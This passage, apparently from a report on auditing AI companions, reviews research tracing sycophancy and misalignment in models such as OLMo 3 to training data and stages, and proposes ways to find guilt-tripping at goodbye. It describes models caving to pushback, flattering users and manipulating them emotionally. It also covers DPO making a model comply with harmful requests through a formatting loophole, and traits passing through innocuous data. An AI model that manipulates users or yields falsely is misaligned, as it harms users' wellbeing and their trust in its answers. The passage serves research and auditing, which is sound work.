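Both versions find only what the auditor thought to look for. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two kinds of training text that taught a model the same seven false facts in different ways, using projections onto eight trait directions in Qwen3.6-27B. Only the sycophancy direction separated the two kinds of text on every fact, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations, and the researchers thought sycophancy was the hardest of the eight traits to interpret as a clear sign of the misalignment they were studying. A company that screens its dialogues for malice and flattery could likewise miss guilt-tripping.

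*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search preference data without choosing a trait first. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into thousands of separate features, many of them recognisable concepts, and then tests which features differ between preferred and rejected replies. On Dolci, a public preference dataset, the method helped show that training weakened the model's resistance to users trying to get round its safeguards. The same search of a companion's preference data might show that expressions of hurt were more common in the preferred replies.

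### Putting the direction into the influence formula

A projection measures what a text resembles, and leaves out what training on it would do to the weights. Concept Influence includes both. It keeps the influence formula but replaces the loss on a particular reply with the strength of the trait:

influence of z on the trait ≈ −g(trait) · H⁻¹ g(z) / n

Here g(trait) is the gradient of the projection onto v, which gives, for each weight, how fast the trait would strengthen if that weight increased slightly. The other symbols are the same as before. With the minus sign, a positive score means the trait would be weaker without z.

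The calculation still needs replies in which to measure the trait. Kowal and colleagues had the fine-tuned model answer test questions, used a judge model to pick the five answers that showed the trait most strongly, and averaged their gradients. They approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC.

They also show that the projection score is a rough version of the same formula. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix and ignoring how changes in the weights pass through the model leaves approximately the difference between the two projections. The table gives the time each method took to score 1,000 examples. For the two influence methods, this time excludes the considerable work of preparing the Hessian.

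| Method | What it measures | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Vector Filter | Projection of the training reply | 57 |
| Projection difference (Chen and others) | Training reply compared with the model's own | 142 |
| Influence function | Effect on the probability of chosen replies | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Effect on the strength of the trait | 1,170 |

To compare accuracy, the researchers used emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They built four datasets, each half good examples and half bad ones. The bad examples were extreme opinions in one dataset, and dangerous medical advice, insecure code and faulty arithmetic in the other three. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset, ranked the examples, removed those at one end of the ranking and retrained.

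Concept Influence gave the best results for evil on all four datasets. Projection did well when the bad examples resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice, but was unreliable on faulty arithmetic, where Vector Filter sometimes failed completely. For sycophancy, the projection difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice. Guilt-tripping dialogues closely resemble the goodbyes an auditor would test, so the projection methods, which need less compute, may be good enough for finding them. They would be less suitable if the behaviour came from data unlike the test questions, such as customer-service scripts about cancelled subscriptions.

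The team also tried real data, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, 2% to 3% of which were toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When fine-tuned on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest, the model again scored 67 for following instructions, but 0.8 for evil. Vector Filter, the simplest and fastest method, did best on this data, though the harm it had to prevent was small.

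Auditors can also trace a trait to training examples without computing a direction for it. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) built their query from ten answers to each of 44 questions. A judge scored the answers, and good and bad ones were given opposite signs so that features common to both cancelled out. The team used EK-FAC to rank 5,900 examples of bad career advice by influence, then removed a fifth of them and retrained OLMo-3-7B twelve times for each test. Removing the most influential fifth reduced misaligned answers from 45% to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised them to almost 55%. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference.

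Deletion worked better here than it did for Luo and colleagues with abstention, but 5 points is a small improvement for removing a fifth of the data. Low-ranked examples also caused harm. When Paulo and colleagues trained on 5% of the data, deliberately chosen to be mild, about 20% of the answers were still misaligned. Their rankings also worked best on the model that had produced them, so an outsider who ranks a companion's training data with a similar open model should expect weaker results.

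### Matching preference pairs to a change in behaviour

Preference data needs a slightly different method, because what the model learns from a pair depends on how the preferred reply differs from the rejected one. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) represents each pair by that difference. The paper comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

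They investigated a fault that nobody had introduced deliberately. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo-2-7B refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time when the user added a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

The method has three steps, all of which use the model's activity before DPO:

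1. For prompts where the two checkpoints behave differently, subtract the activity on the earlier checkpoint's reply from the activity on the later one's. The average of these differences, called the probe, represents the change in behaviour.
2. For each training pair, subtract the activity on the rejected reply from the activity on the preferred one.
3. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between their difference and the probe.

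Xiao and Aranguri built the probe from 150 prompts and checked it by steering. Adding it to the earlier checkpoint made that model comply with harmful requests, but only when the formatting instruction was present. This suggests that the probe captured this particular fault rather than a general willingness to do harm. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred reply complied with an explicit or insulting request and the rejected one refused.

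The researchers removed the top 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs in the training data, about 8%, and repeated DPO. On 120 test prompts from real users, the rate of harmful replies fell by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead, so that the rejected reply became the preferred one, cut the rate by 78% but slightly worsened the model's arithmetic.

With this many pairs removed, the probe did better than two other methods, a version of the gradient method LESS and a language model that judged the toxicity of each reply. When the researchers removed far fewer pairs, both of the other methods did better than the probe. Scoring the full dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes building the probe, for which the researchers describe generating 3.2 million replies. They started from 8,000 prompts and generated 100 replies to each prompt from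 each of the two checkpoints with the formatting instruction, and another 100 without it.

Twenty language models wrote the replies in the dataset. Removing every pair that involved four of them cut the harmful behaviour by 84%. But the ranking methods each produced a different list of the four worst models, and the list that reduced the behaviour most came from a variant of the probe. An auditor trying to identify the supplier responsible for a companion's guilt trips might therefore reach a different answer with a different method.

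### When removing the top examples does nothing

The successes so far involve either planted bad examples or a specific fault that appeared in one training stage. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove a chatbot's ordinary habits, including telling distressed users that their feelings are valid, which is close to what a companion does.

They fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B on 25,000 examples using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. They ranked the examples with probes, other methods based on the model's internal activity, EK-FAC and a language-model judge, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. For most of the seven habits, no method clearly beat removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings", yet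 removing 10% of the data did not make the model use that combination any less. Filtering clearly reduced only one habit, refusing harmful requests.

When Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chats and removed half of the mixture, most of the rankings worked, so the methods themselves were not broken.

| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Misaligned answers after retraining |
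|---|---|
| None removed | 18.7% |
| At random | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 12.2% |
| Activity-based similarity | 6.1% |
| Probe | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 0% |

The judge, which only read each example, did best, which makes sense because the advice was obviously bad. Blatant guilt trips may be just as easy to recognise. Anyone proposing a method based on internal activity should therefore compare it with a judge as well as with random removal.

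Rosser and Lee favour the explanation that the model had already learned many of these habits before fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant character that almost any chat data brings out. When they fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, all the habits except refusal still appeared, though the model validated feelings less often. Their training runs were small, and they say the explanation needs more work. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) also found that filtering with Goodfire's method barely reduced sycophancy, because the source of the sycophancy was spread across the preference data.

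Whether filtering works for a companion probably depends on where the guilt-tripping came from. If the company commissioned a few hundred possessive dialogues, the case resembles the planted financial advice, and filtering has a good chance of working. If the base model already has a clingy romantic persona that any romantic fine-tuning will bring out, removing the clingiest examples may change little. The coding experiment suggests that an auditor could tell these cases apart by fine-tuning the base model on affectionate chats that contain no goodbyes and no complaints about being alone. If the resulting model guilt-trips people as often as the finished companion does, the suspect dialogues weren't necessary to produce the behaviour.

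### A search for guilt at goodbye

The studies above were on other traits, so the following is a proposal for applying their methods to guilt-tripping. This requires access to the model before fine-tuning, the fine-tuning data and enough computing power to retrain the model.

The choice of contrast pairs matters most. If the auditor compares guilt trips with cheerful goodbyes, the resulting direction will probably also track sadness, while comparing them with curt goodbyes may produce a direction that also tracks warmth. Both replies in a pair should therefore express the same affection and regret, and only one should make the user responsible for the companion's feelings.

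| Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|
| "I'll miss you. Sleep well!" | "I'll miss you. I won't sleep now, but you go." |
| "I love you. Talk tomorrow?" | "Do you even love me? Say it before you go." |
| "Today was hard, and talking to you helped." | "Today was hard, and now you're leaving as well." |

Real complaints are a good source of material for these pairs. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that her companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love, as in the second row. As with influence queries, the auditor would need several hundred varied pairs. Raters would also need to confirm that the two sides of each pair differ in pressure and little else.

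The auditor would then compute the direction at several layers and steer the model with each version, testing on goodbyes not used to find the direction. Raters should score the model's replies for other qualities as well as guilt.

| Steering (invented results) | Guilt trips | Warmth out of 100 | Sadness out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the direction | 8% | 70 | 24 |
| None | 30% | 72 | 27 |
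| Towards the direction | 65% | 68 | 33 |

In this example, guilt trips change greatly while warmth hardly changes, so the direction mostly tracks pressure. If sadness had risen from 27 to 80, the auditor would need better pairs before searching the data, because the search would otherwise return bereavement stories and break-up songs.

Next, the auditor would score every fine-tuning example by how much further along the direction its reply lies than the model's own reply. For preference data, the score would be the preferred reply's position along the direction minus the rejected reply's. The auditor would then remove the top-scoring 5% of examples, retrain, and send the same goodbyes to the new model.

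Retraining is necessary because a high score shows only that an example resembles guilt-tripping. A long scene in which a character resents being left may score highly but have almost no effect if the model could already write such scenes and they don't influence how it speaks for itself in a chat. The effect also depends on the training method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which LoRA training on insecure code activated a harmful persona in a model, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did not. Two companies could therefore train on the same dialogues and see different shifts along the direction.

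*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's preferences for particular animals drifted during fine-tuning even when the data contained no bias towards any of them, and that the preferences that were strongest at the start drifted most. A companion that guilt-trips often may likewise do so more or less often after retraining for reasons unrelated to the removed examples. As with influence functions, the auditor therefore needs to compare the retrained model with repeated control runs, which here remove examples that are equally affectionate but apply no pressure.

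### Traits that pass through innocuous data

Even a perfect search for guilt-tripping text could miss the cause of the behaviour. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from text unrelated to it, which they call subliminal learning (*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, 2026, first circulated in 2025).

In the main experiment, researchers told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A filter removed everything except properly formatted numbers. The researchers then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on these lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference showed no such shift.

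The effect extended beyond animals to misalignment. The team trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code until it became misaligned, then had it solve school mathematics problems. They deleted wrong answers and anything that looked misaligned. A student trained on the remaining solutions gave misaligned answers to about 8% of neutral questions, compared with under 1% for students of aligned teachers.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that partly explains how traits pass from a teacher model to a student. If both start from the same weights, a small training step in which the student imitates the teacher on any text will move the student's weights in roughly the direction that the teacher's weights moved. The experiments were consistent with this, as traits generally passed only between models that started from the same or closely matched weights.

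Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, dispute how general the effect is. In the open models they tested, it was strongest at certain sizes of the LoRA add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. For example, a Qwen model normally mentioned wolves in 9% of answers. After training with its default system prompt, it did so in up to 50% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but never in more than about 13% when tested without a system prompt. They could not run the same test on GPT-4.1 because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

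Nobody has shown that guilt-tripping can spread this way. Nature Asia's summary of the original study describes favourite animals and trees as simple traits and says more complex ones need further research. But the conditions could easily occur at a companion company. Developers often train a new version on chats from an old one, as Meta did with its characters, and both versions may start from the same base model. LoRA is popular because it lowers training costs, and a companion often keeps the same system prompt in training and in use. If the old version guilt-tripped users, deleting every guilt trip from its chats might not prevent the new version from learning to do the same.

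A trait direction may not help here. When Cloud and colleagues put numbers generated by the owl-preferring teacher into a model's prompt instead of training on them, the model's preference for owls did not increase. A screen that measures a model's internal activity as it processes the text could fail for the same reason, though they didn't test one.

A more direct test is to change the model that wrote the data. The auditor would use an unrelated model that doesn't guilt-trip users to write new replies to the same messages, then fine-tune one copy of the base model on these replies and another on the old companion's filtered chats. If only the second copy guilt-trips people, and raters can find no guilt-tripping in the chats it was trained on, a hidden signal is a serious possibility. The company would then need records of which model wrote each training example, since the text alone would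 not reveal it.

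## Comparing training stages: two studies of sycophancy

An auditor can find out when in training a behaviour appeared, without searching the data, by running the same test on every saved checkpoint and seeing where the rate jumps. If a companion guilt-trips people at 5% of goodbyes after fine-tuning and 30% after preference training, the auditor should look for the cause in preference training.

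No companion company has published a comparison of its model's training stages. Researchers have made several such comparisons for sycophancy, because a few open-model developers release a checkpoint after each stage and most of the training data. Two of these studies, both from 2026, seem to reach opposite conclusions about the model OLMo 3.

Sycophancy is an imperfect stand-in for companion manipulation. Both are ways of handling tension with a user, and approval ratings could reward either. But a sycophantic model gives in to what the user wants, while a companion that guilt-trips a user for leaving resists it. Training that makes a model more compliant might even make it less likely to resist when a user says goodbye. Many sycophancy tests also rely on questions that have a right answer, unlike a user's goodbye. The two studies are therefore better evidence about the method of comparing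 training stages than about where a companion's behaviour comes from.

### What a jump between checkpoints means

The size of the jump at one stage may depend on the stages before it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes a way to separate these effects by training models along five routes: fine-tuning alone, or fine-tuning followed by DPO, reinforcement learning, or both in either order. This takes far more computing power than testing existing checkpoints.

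Two released checkpoints can also differ by more than one change. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the developers of OLMo 3 made its ordinary chat version by fine-tuning a version they had already fine-tuned to reason step by step, rather than the base model. A comparison of the base model with the fine-tuned chat model therefore covers two rounds of training on different data.

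A result for one model also may not hold for a larger one from the same family. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how much each training stage narrowed the range of stories that OLMo 2 models wrote. Fine-tuning had about twice the effect of DPO in the model with 7 billion weights, but DPO had the larger effect in the one with 13 billion.

### The case against blaming preference training

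Researchers often attribute sycophancy to preference training, reasoning that people like to hear that they are right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B, using three existing benchmarks.

- SycEval concerns facts. The model answers maths and medical questions, and another model argues against its answers. When the model was right, the pushback always proposes a specific wrong answer, sometimes backed by an invented journal article. Half of the pushback comes after the model's answer and half comes before the question. The score is the share of pushback that turns a right answer into a wrong one.
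- The Perez benchmark concerns opinions. A user gives a short biography that includes a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks the model which of two positions it supports. The score is the share of replies that side with the user, so 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT concerns social situations. It measures how often the model emotionally validates people who ask for advice, avoids giving them direct guidance, and accepts doubtful assumptions. Some of the people are Reddit users whose readers had judged them to be in the wrong.

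The scores in the table are percentages. The final OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models had a further round of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as maths. The final SmolLM3 is a blend of two checkpoints.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval (facts) | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
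| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez (opinions) | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT (social) | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned model already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in only four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and fine-tuning establish most of a model's sycophancy, and that preference training contributes less, and less consistently.

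The scores support this conclusion for SmolLM3 and mostly for Tülu 3. OLMo 3 fits it less well, since it accounts for three of the four increases. The 92% figure also understates the importance of later stages, because it counts the whole score, including the part present from the start. OLMo 3's agreement with users on opinions rose by 21.9 points between the base model and the final one. Fine-tuning added 8.0 of those points, preference training 2.2 and the final reinforcement learning 11.7. More than half of the rise therefore came from the final stage, which was supposed to reward correct answers.

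Averaging can also hide changes. Emotional validation is the ELEPHANT result most relevant to companions. The fine-tuned version of OLMo 3 validated the Reddit users who were in the wrong in 74.0% of replies, and the preference-trained version did so in 87.6%. In the other two models, the rate fell during preference training. On ordinary advice questions, OLMo 3's validation rate had already risen at fine-tuning, from 47% of the base model's coherent replies to 84%. The benchmark's crowdsourced human replies validated the person 19% of the time.

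The scores for base models are the least reliable in the table. Base models often produced unrelated text, and on ELEPHANT only 15% to 48% of their replies were usable, so the size of the increase from base model to fine-tuned model depends partly on how one treats the unusable replies.

### Scoring the data for sycophancy

Yang and colleagues then looked at the training data. They used 450 opinion questions to compute a sycophancy direction for each final model and projected samples from each dataset onto that direction.

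The average scores for fine-tuning data and preference data were similar. But the models had seen between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and for each model the four highest-scoring datasets came from fine-tuning. The researchers take this as a sign that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during fine-tuning.

This part of the study is weaker than the benchmark results. Two of the three highest-scoring datasets for OLMo 3 consist of school maths problems, and the third contains Python exercises. A typical problem in the top dataset concerns a beef farmer named Mr. Johnson who doubts a news report about the weight of cows. It's hard to see how calculating the average weight of his herd would teach a model about flattery. The researchers note that high-scoring examples tend to have named characters and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun",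 so the direction may partly track tone and subject.

Steering also worked poorly on OLMo 3. Pushing the model along the direction at the layer used for scoring raised its sycophancy on open-ended questions from 27.2 to only 28.0 out of 100, though pushing it the other way lowered the score to 16.2. Steering towards sycophancy had a large effect on the other two models.

Counting examples can also mislead because the effect of DPO may depend less on the average level of sycophancy in preference data than on whether the preferred reply is more sycophantic than the rejected one. In all three models' data, the preferred replies were slightly more sycophantic. Preference training could therefore have a strong effect even if fine-tuning supplied far more of the sycophantic examples.

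### The case for blaming it

Blank and colleagues instead tested OLMo 3 by having the user object after the model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, without suggesting another answer. The eleven objections ranged from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research proved the answer incorrect. They used 1,000 questions that every model in their study had answered correctly at first, and counted how often each model switched to a wrong answer.

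OLMo 3 gave in 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. The final reinforcement learning left the rate almost unchanged at 33%. With 11,000 conversations per checkpoint, the margin of error is about one point, so chance can't explain the 20-point increase after preference training.

The explanation seems to be how the developers made the preference data. In about half of the 260,000 pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred reply and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected reply, and nobody judged which was better. This method, called delta learning, relies on the larger model usually being better, so that the student can learn from the difference. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 chose between replies from a pool of open models.

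The two Qwen models differ in sycophancy as well as quality, with the large one giving in to 13.6% of objections on the same test and the small one to 0.6%. When Blank and colleagues trained the fine-tuned OLMo 3 on only the pairs of Qwen replies, it gave in about 35% of the time (38% in the paper's appendix). When they swapped the labels so that the small model's replies were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. Training on only the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 resulted in a rate of 21%.

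They repeated the training with other pairs of teacher models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, 15 pairs in all. To predict the student's rate, they used

ln(s_preferred / s_rejected)

where s is the rate at which each teacher caves. Since DPO works on relative probabilities, a ratio between the teachers is a natural thing for the student to learn. For the original Qwen pair, the ratio is about 22 and its logarithm about 3.1. Swapping the labels changes the sign. Across the pairs, this number accounted for about three quarters of the variation in how often the students caved.

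Teachers that caved more were usually also larger and more capable, so it is hard to tell which difference the student learned from. The swap with the smallest Qwen model also lowered the student's score on a general knowledge test from 58% to 39%, largely because the student often failed to give a readable answer.

Two other pairs in the appendix help to separate the explanations, but their results conflict. In the OLMo 2 family, the smaller model caves more often than the larger one. Students that learned to prefer the smaller model's replies caved more (18%) than students that learned to prefer the larger one's (12%), as the sycophancy explanation predicts. Qwen3-4B also caves slightly more often than Qwen3-14B, but students that learned to prefer the larger model's replies caved more (24.5%) than those that learned to prefer the smaller one's (6.6%). Students therefore probably pick up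 more from a teacher than its tendency to cave. Something else about large models' replies, perhaps their readiness to revise or elaborate, may contribute.

The finding that the choice of teachers matters is better supported, because it also holds for Tülu 3. That model's official preference training reduced caving from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues repeated the training from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, using the same prompts but new replies written by the two Qwen models, caving rose to 27%.

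### A signal with no examples

Although training on OLMo 3's preference data makes the model cave, Blank and colleagues found no conversations in that data where the assistant wrongly backed down after a user corrected a fact. Only 4% of the data consisted of conversations with more than one exchange, and a keyword search followed by an automated check found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact.

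The preferred replies were also no more likely to agree with users in general. A language model scored all 260,000 pairs and found agreement in 5.9% of the preferred replies and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the preferred one just 10.6% of the time, so on the surface the data favoured correcting people.

The team then tried to filter the effect out with Goodfire's probe method, but removing as many as 60,000 pairs did not reduce the caving. A separate study, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), also tried to find the source in OLMo 3's preference data. Removing 30,000 pairs with its probe reduced sycophancy only slightly.

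The filters may have failed because the methods ranked the wrong examples highly, but another experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Blank and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model on random samples of the Qwen pairs.

| Pairs in the random sample | Rate of caving after training |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
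| 100,000 | 33.0% |

The rate of caving rises steadily with the amount of data, and almost any 75,000 pairs are enough to match the official checkpoint. Removing 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs therefore still leaves far more than enough. With OLMo 3's own training settings, the 25,000 pairs that best matched an instruction to yield to social pressure produced no more caving than 25,000 random pairs.

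Most plausibly, each pair carries a slight trace of how the two teachers differ, and the effect becomes visible only over many pairs. This resembles subliminal learning, although that generally required models with matching starting weights, and Qwen and OLMo are separate families. The contrast between preferred and rejected replies also matters. When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the preferred replies alone, caving rose to only 21%. Six other training methods that use both kinds of reply raised it at least as much as DPO did.

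So a behaviour can come from how a company made a dataset, even when every example looks harmless, as all 260,000 pairs do in this case.

### How both results can hold for OLMo 3

The two studies tested the same released checkpoints. In both, preference training reduced caving to pushback in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 3. The size of the OLMo 3 increase differed, with Yang and colleagues finding a rise of 3 points on SycEval and Blank and colleagues a rise of 19 points.

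Much of the difference comes from what the user says. Every SycEval pushback against a right answer names a wrong alternative, while the eleven objections name none. Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that do name one, such as "But isn't the answer B?", and reported the results in their appendix.

| OLMo 3 checkpoint | Objection names no answer | Objection names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
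| Fine-tuned | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| Preference-trained | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| Final | 33.0% | 94.5% |

On the same questions and models, preference training either more than doubles how often the models cave or has no effect, depending on whether the user suggests an answer. Under the stronger pressure, the fine-tuned model caved almost every time even before preference training, so the rate could hardly rise further.

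The starting rate may also explain why OLMo 3's results on SycEval moved in opposite directions on medical and maths questions. After fine-tuning, the model already gave in to 87% of the pushback on medical questions, and preference training lowered this to 82%. On maths questions, the rate rose from 47% to 54%. But a low starting rate doesn't always lead to a rise, since Tülu 3 started at 28% on maths and fell. The tests also differ in other ways, as SycEval allows long answers and applies half of its pressure before the model has answered.

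A rate can also mislead because it records only whether the answer changed. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, split this into two parts. The first, which they call the gap, is how strongly the model favoured its own answer to begin with:

gap = ln(probability of its own answer / probability of the suggested answer)

The second, the push, is how much the user's suggestion reduces the gap. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

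Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and another answer 30%, a gap of 0.7 in natural log probability. The user suggests the other answer, and the probabilities become 35% and 50%. The gap is now −0.4, so the push was 1.1 and the model switches. After training, the model starts at 96% and 2%, a gap of 3.9. The suggestion moves it to 70% and 25%, a gap of 1.0. The model keeps its answer and counts as resistant, but the push was 2.9, nearly three times as large.

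Yao and colleagues found this kind of change in 13 checkpoints from five model families, not including OLMo 3. Later training made the models much more confident in their answers, so they switched less often when a suggestion came with the question, even though in most families the suggestion moved them at least as much as it moved the base models. The base models already gave a professor's suggestion more weight than an unreliable stranger's. When they met a bare objection to an answer they had already stated, the base models mostly kept it, while every later checkpoint gave up its answer more often. The researchers conclude that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins.

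*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) complicates this division. The study followed 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories, using short moral dilemmas. In one, a person puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict, so every checkpoint had the same position to defend, and compared the effect of an opposing opinion with that of a neutral remark. Most of the models already yielded to the opposing opinion before fine-tuning began. In OLMo 3, yielding rose sharply during mid-training, a late part of pretraining in which the developers add selected data, here including instructions and answers.

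The answer to when OLMo 3 became sycophantic therefore changes with the test.

| What the test measures | Study | Stage with the largest increase in OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a given moral verdict when the user disagrees | Huang and Cai | Mid-training (from 24 to 59 points above a neutral remark) |
| Validating people who ask for advice | Yang and colleagues | Fine-tuning (from 47% to 84%) |
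| Dropping a correct answer after a bare objection | Blank and colleagues | Preference training (from 12% to 32%) |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | Yang and colleagues | Final reinforcement learning (from 82% to 94%) |

Not every study covered every stage, so an earlier jump could be missing from some rows. Blank and colleagues, for example, did not test the base model. But the table still rules out the simple claim that sycophancy comes from one stage. The same caution applies to companions, because guilt-tripping at goodbye, jealousy of friends and refusing to accept a break-up are different behaviours, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

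### What this says about engagement rewards

Neither study shows whether the engagement rewards that companion companies use encourage manipulation, because none of these models trained on engagement. Half of OLMo 3's "preference" labels came from a rule about which model had written the text, and most of the others came from GPT-4.1. None recorded a user's rating or how many messages followed a reply. Yang and colleagues' results therefore cannot prove that a company's engagement reward is harmless, nor can Blank and colleagues' results prove that training on user approval leads to manipulation. Meta's experiment with hearts and OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update are closer evidence, since both involved signals from real users.

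The studies do suggest a risk unrelated to engagement. Suppose a company trains a new companion with delta learning, using its large current model to write the preferred replies and a small, blander model to write the rejected ones. When users say goodbye, the large model guilt-trips them 30% of the time and the small one 1%. The company removes every goodbye from the data before training. If guilt-tripping spreads as caving did, the new companion could still become more manipulative. Nobody has tested this, but an auditor could do so by measuring both models on the same goodbyes, then repeating the training with preferred replies from an equally capable model that doesn't guilt-trip.

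A behaviour may also not originate in the training stage where it first appears. Yang and colleagues point out that much of the fine-tuning data for their three models came from other companies' chatbots, which had already been through preference training. A researcher comparing checkpoints could therefore blame fine-tuning for habits that a reward had produced in another company's model.

### The checkpoints a companion developer should keep

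Researchers could make these comparisons only because the open models' developers saved and published the intermediate stages. A companion company needn't publish anything, but an auditor can't recover a checkpoint that the company has deleted, so a useful archive would include unreleased versions as well as released ones.

| What to keep | What an auditor can find out from it |
|---|---|
| The exact base or chat model the company started from | Whether the behaviour was there before the company did any training |
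| A checkpoint before and after each round of fine-tuning | Whether commissioned dialogues, role-play or old chats increased it |
| Checkpoints before, during and after preference training | Whether a reward increased it, and whether the rise was sudden or gradual |
| Each reward model, and the labels behind it | Whether the change in behaviour follows a change in what the reward favoured |
| The models that wrote training replies, with a record of who wrote what | Whether changing the writer removes the behaviour |
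| Every version that users received, including those in A/B tests | Which version a particular user was talking to |

A company can easily store many checkpoints. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so fifty checkpoints would fit on an ordinary hard drive. To restart training exactly from a saved point, the company would also need the optimiser's running averages, which take up several times as much space as the weights, so it might save those only between stages.

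A company's own checkpoints are also much more informative than a similar public model. Huang and Cai compared models that shared a base but had different later training. These models could give in to pressure at similar average rates but on different questions. For Tülu 3 70B, the researchers listed the fifth of questions on which the final model was most sensitive to pressure. A list predicted from its own preference-trained checkpoint was about 90% correct, compared with about 50% for one from a related model with the same base. An auditor who tested a related public model instead of the companion's own could therefore estimate the average rate reasonably well but miss many of the messages that trigger guilt-tripping.

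The test should cover several kinds of pressure, since a difference between checkpoints may appear with some wordings and not others. An auditor might send each checkpoint a plain good night, a goodbye with a reason, a second goodbye after the companion has already objected, and a message about dinner with a friend, and record a separate rate for each. If the companion already pleads at 97% of second goodbyes after fine-tuning, that rate has little room to rise, so the auditor can only tell from the gentler messages whether the reward made the pleading worse.

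Counting guilt trips can miss a change in rare behaviour. Suppose the chance of a guilt trip rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 during fine-tuning. A sample of 200 goodbyes would probably contain none at either checkpoint. With access to the weights, the auditor can calculate the probability each checkpoint assigns to a fixed set of guilt trips and divide it by the probability of equally affectionate replies without pressure. A steady rise in that ratio would show the behaviour developing before users could notice it.

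Once a stage stands out, the auditor would return to the checkpoint before it and repeat the stage with one thing changed, such as the reward, the dialogues or the model that wrote the replies. Each version needs several training runs because results can vary by chance from run to run. The official OLMo 3 checkpoints come from a single run each, so the narrow margins of error in these studies account for the choice of questions but not for this variation.

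## What attribution can contribute to accountability

A company that has kept its checkpoints, training data and reward models could probably find out where most of its companion's guilt-tripping came from. The people with the strongest reason to ask usually start with much less evidence. A user has only the app, and a regulator or a claimant's lawyer has only what the company hands over. What they need to prove depends on the law they rely on, and under some laws the origin of a behaviour doesn't matter.

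### What each level of access allows

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The public app | How often the behaviour occurs now, and with which characters and messages | Which hidden layer produces it, and what the app did last year |
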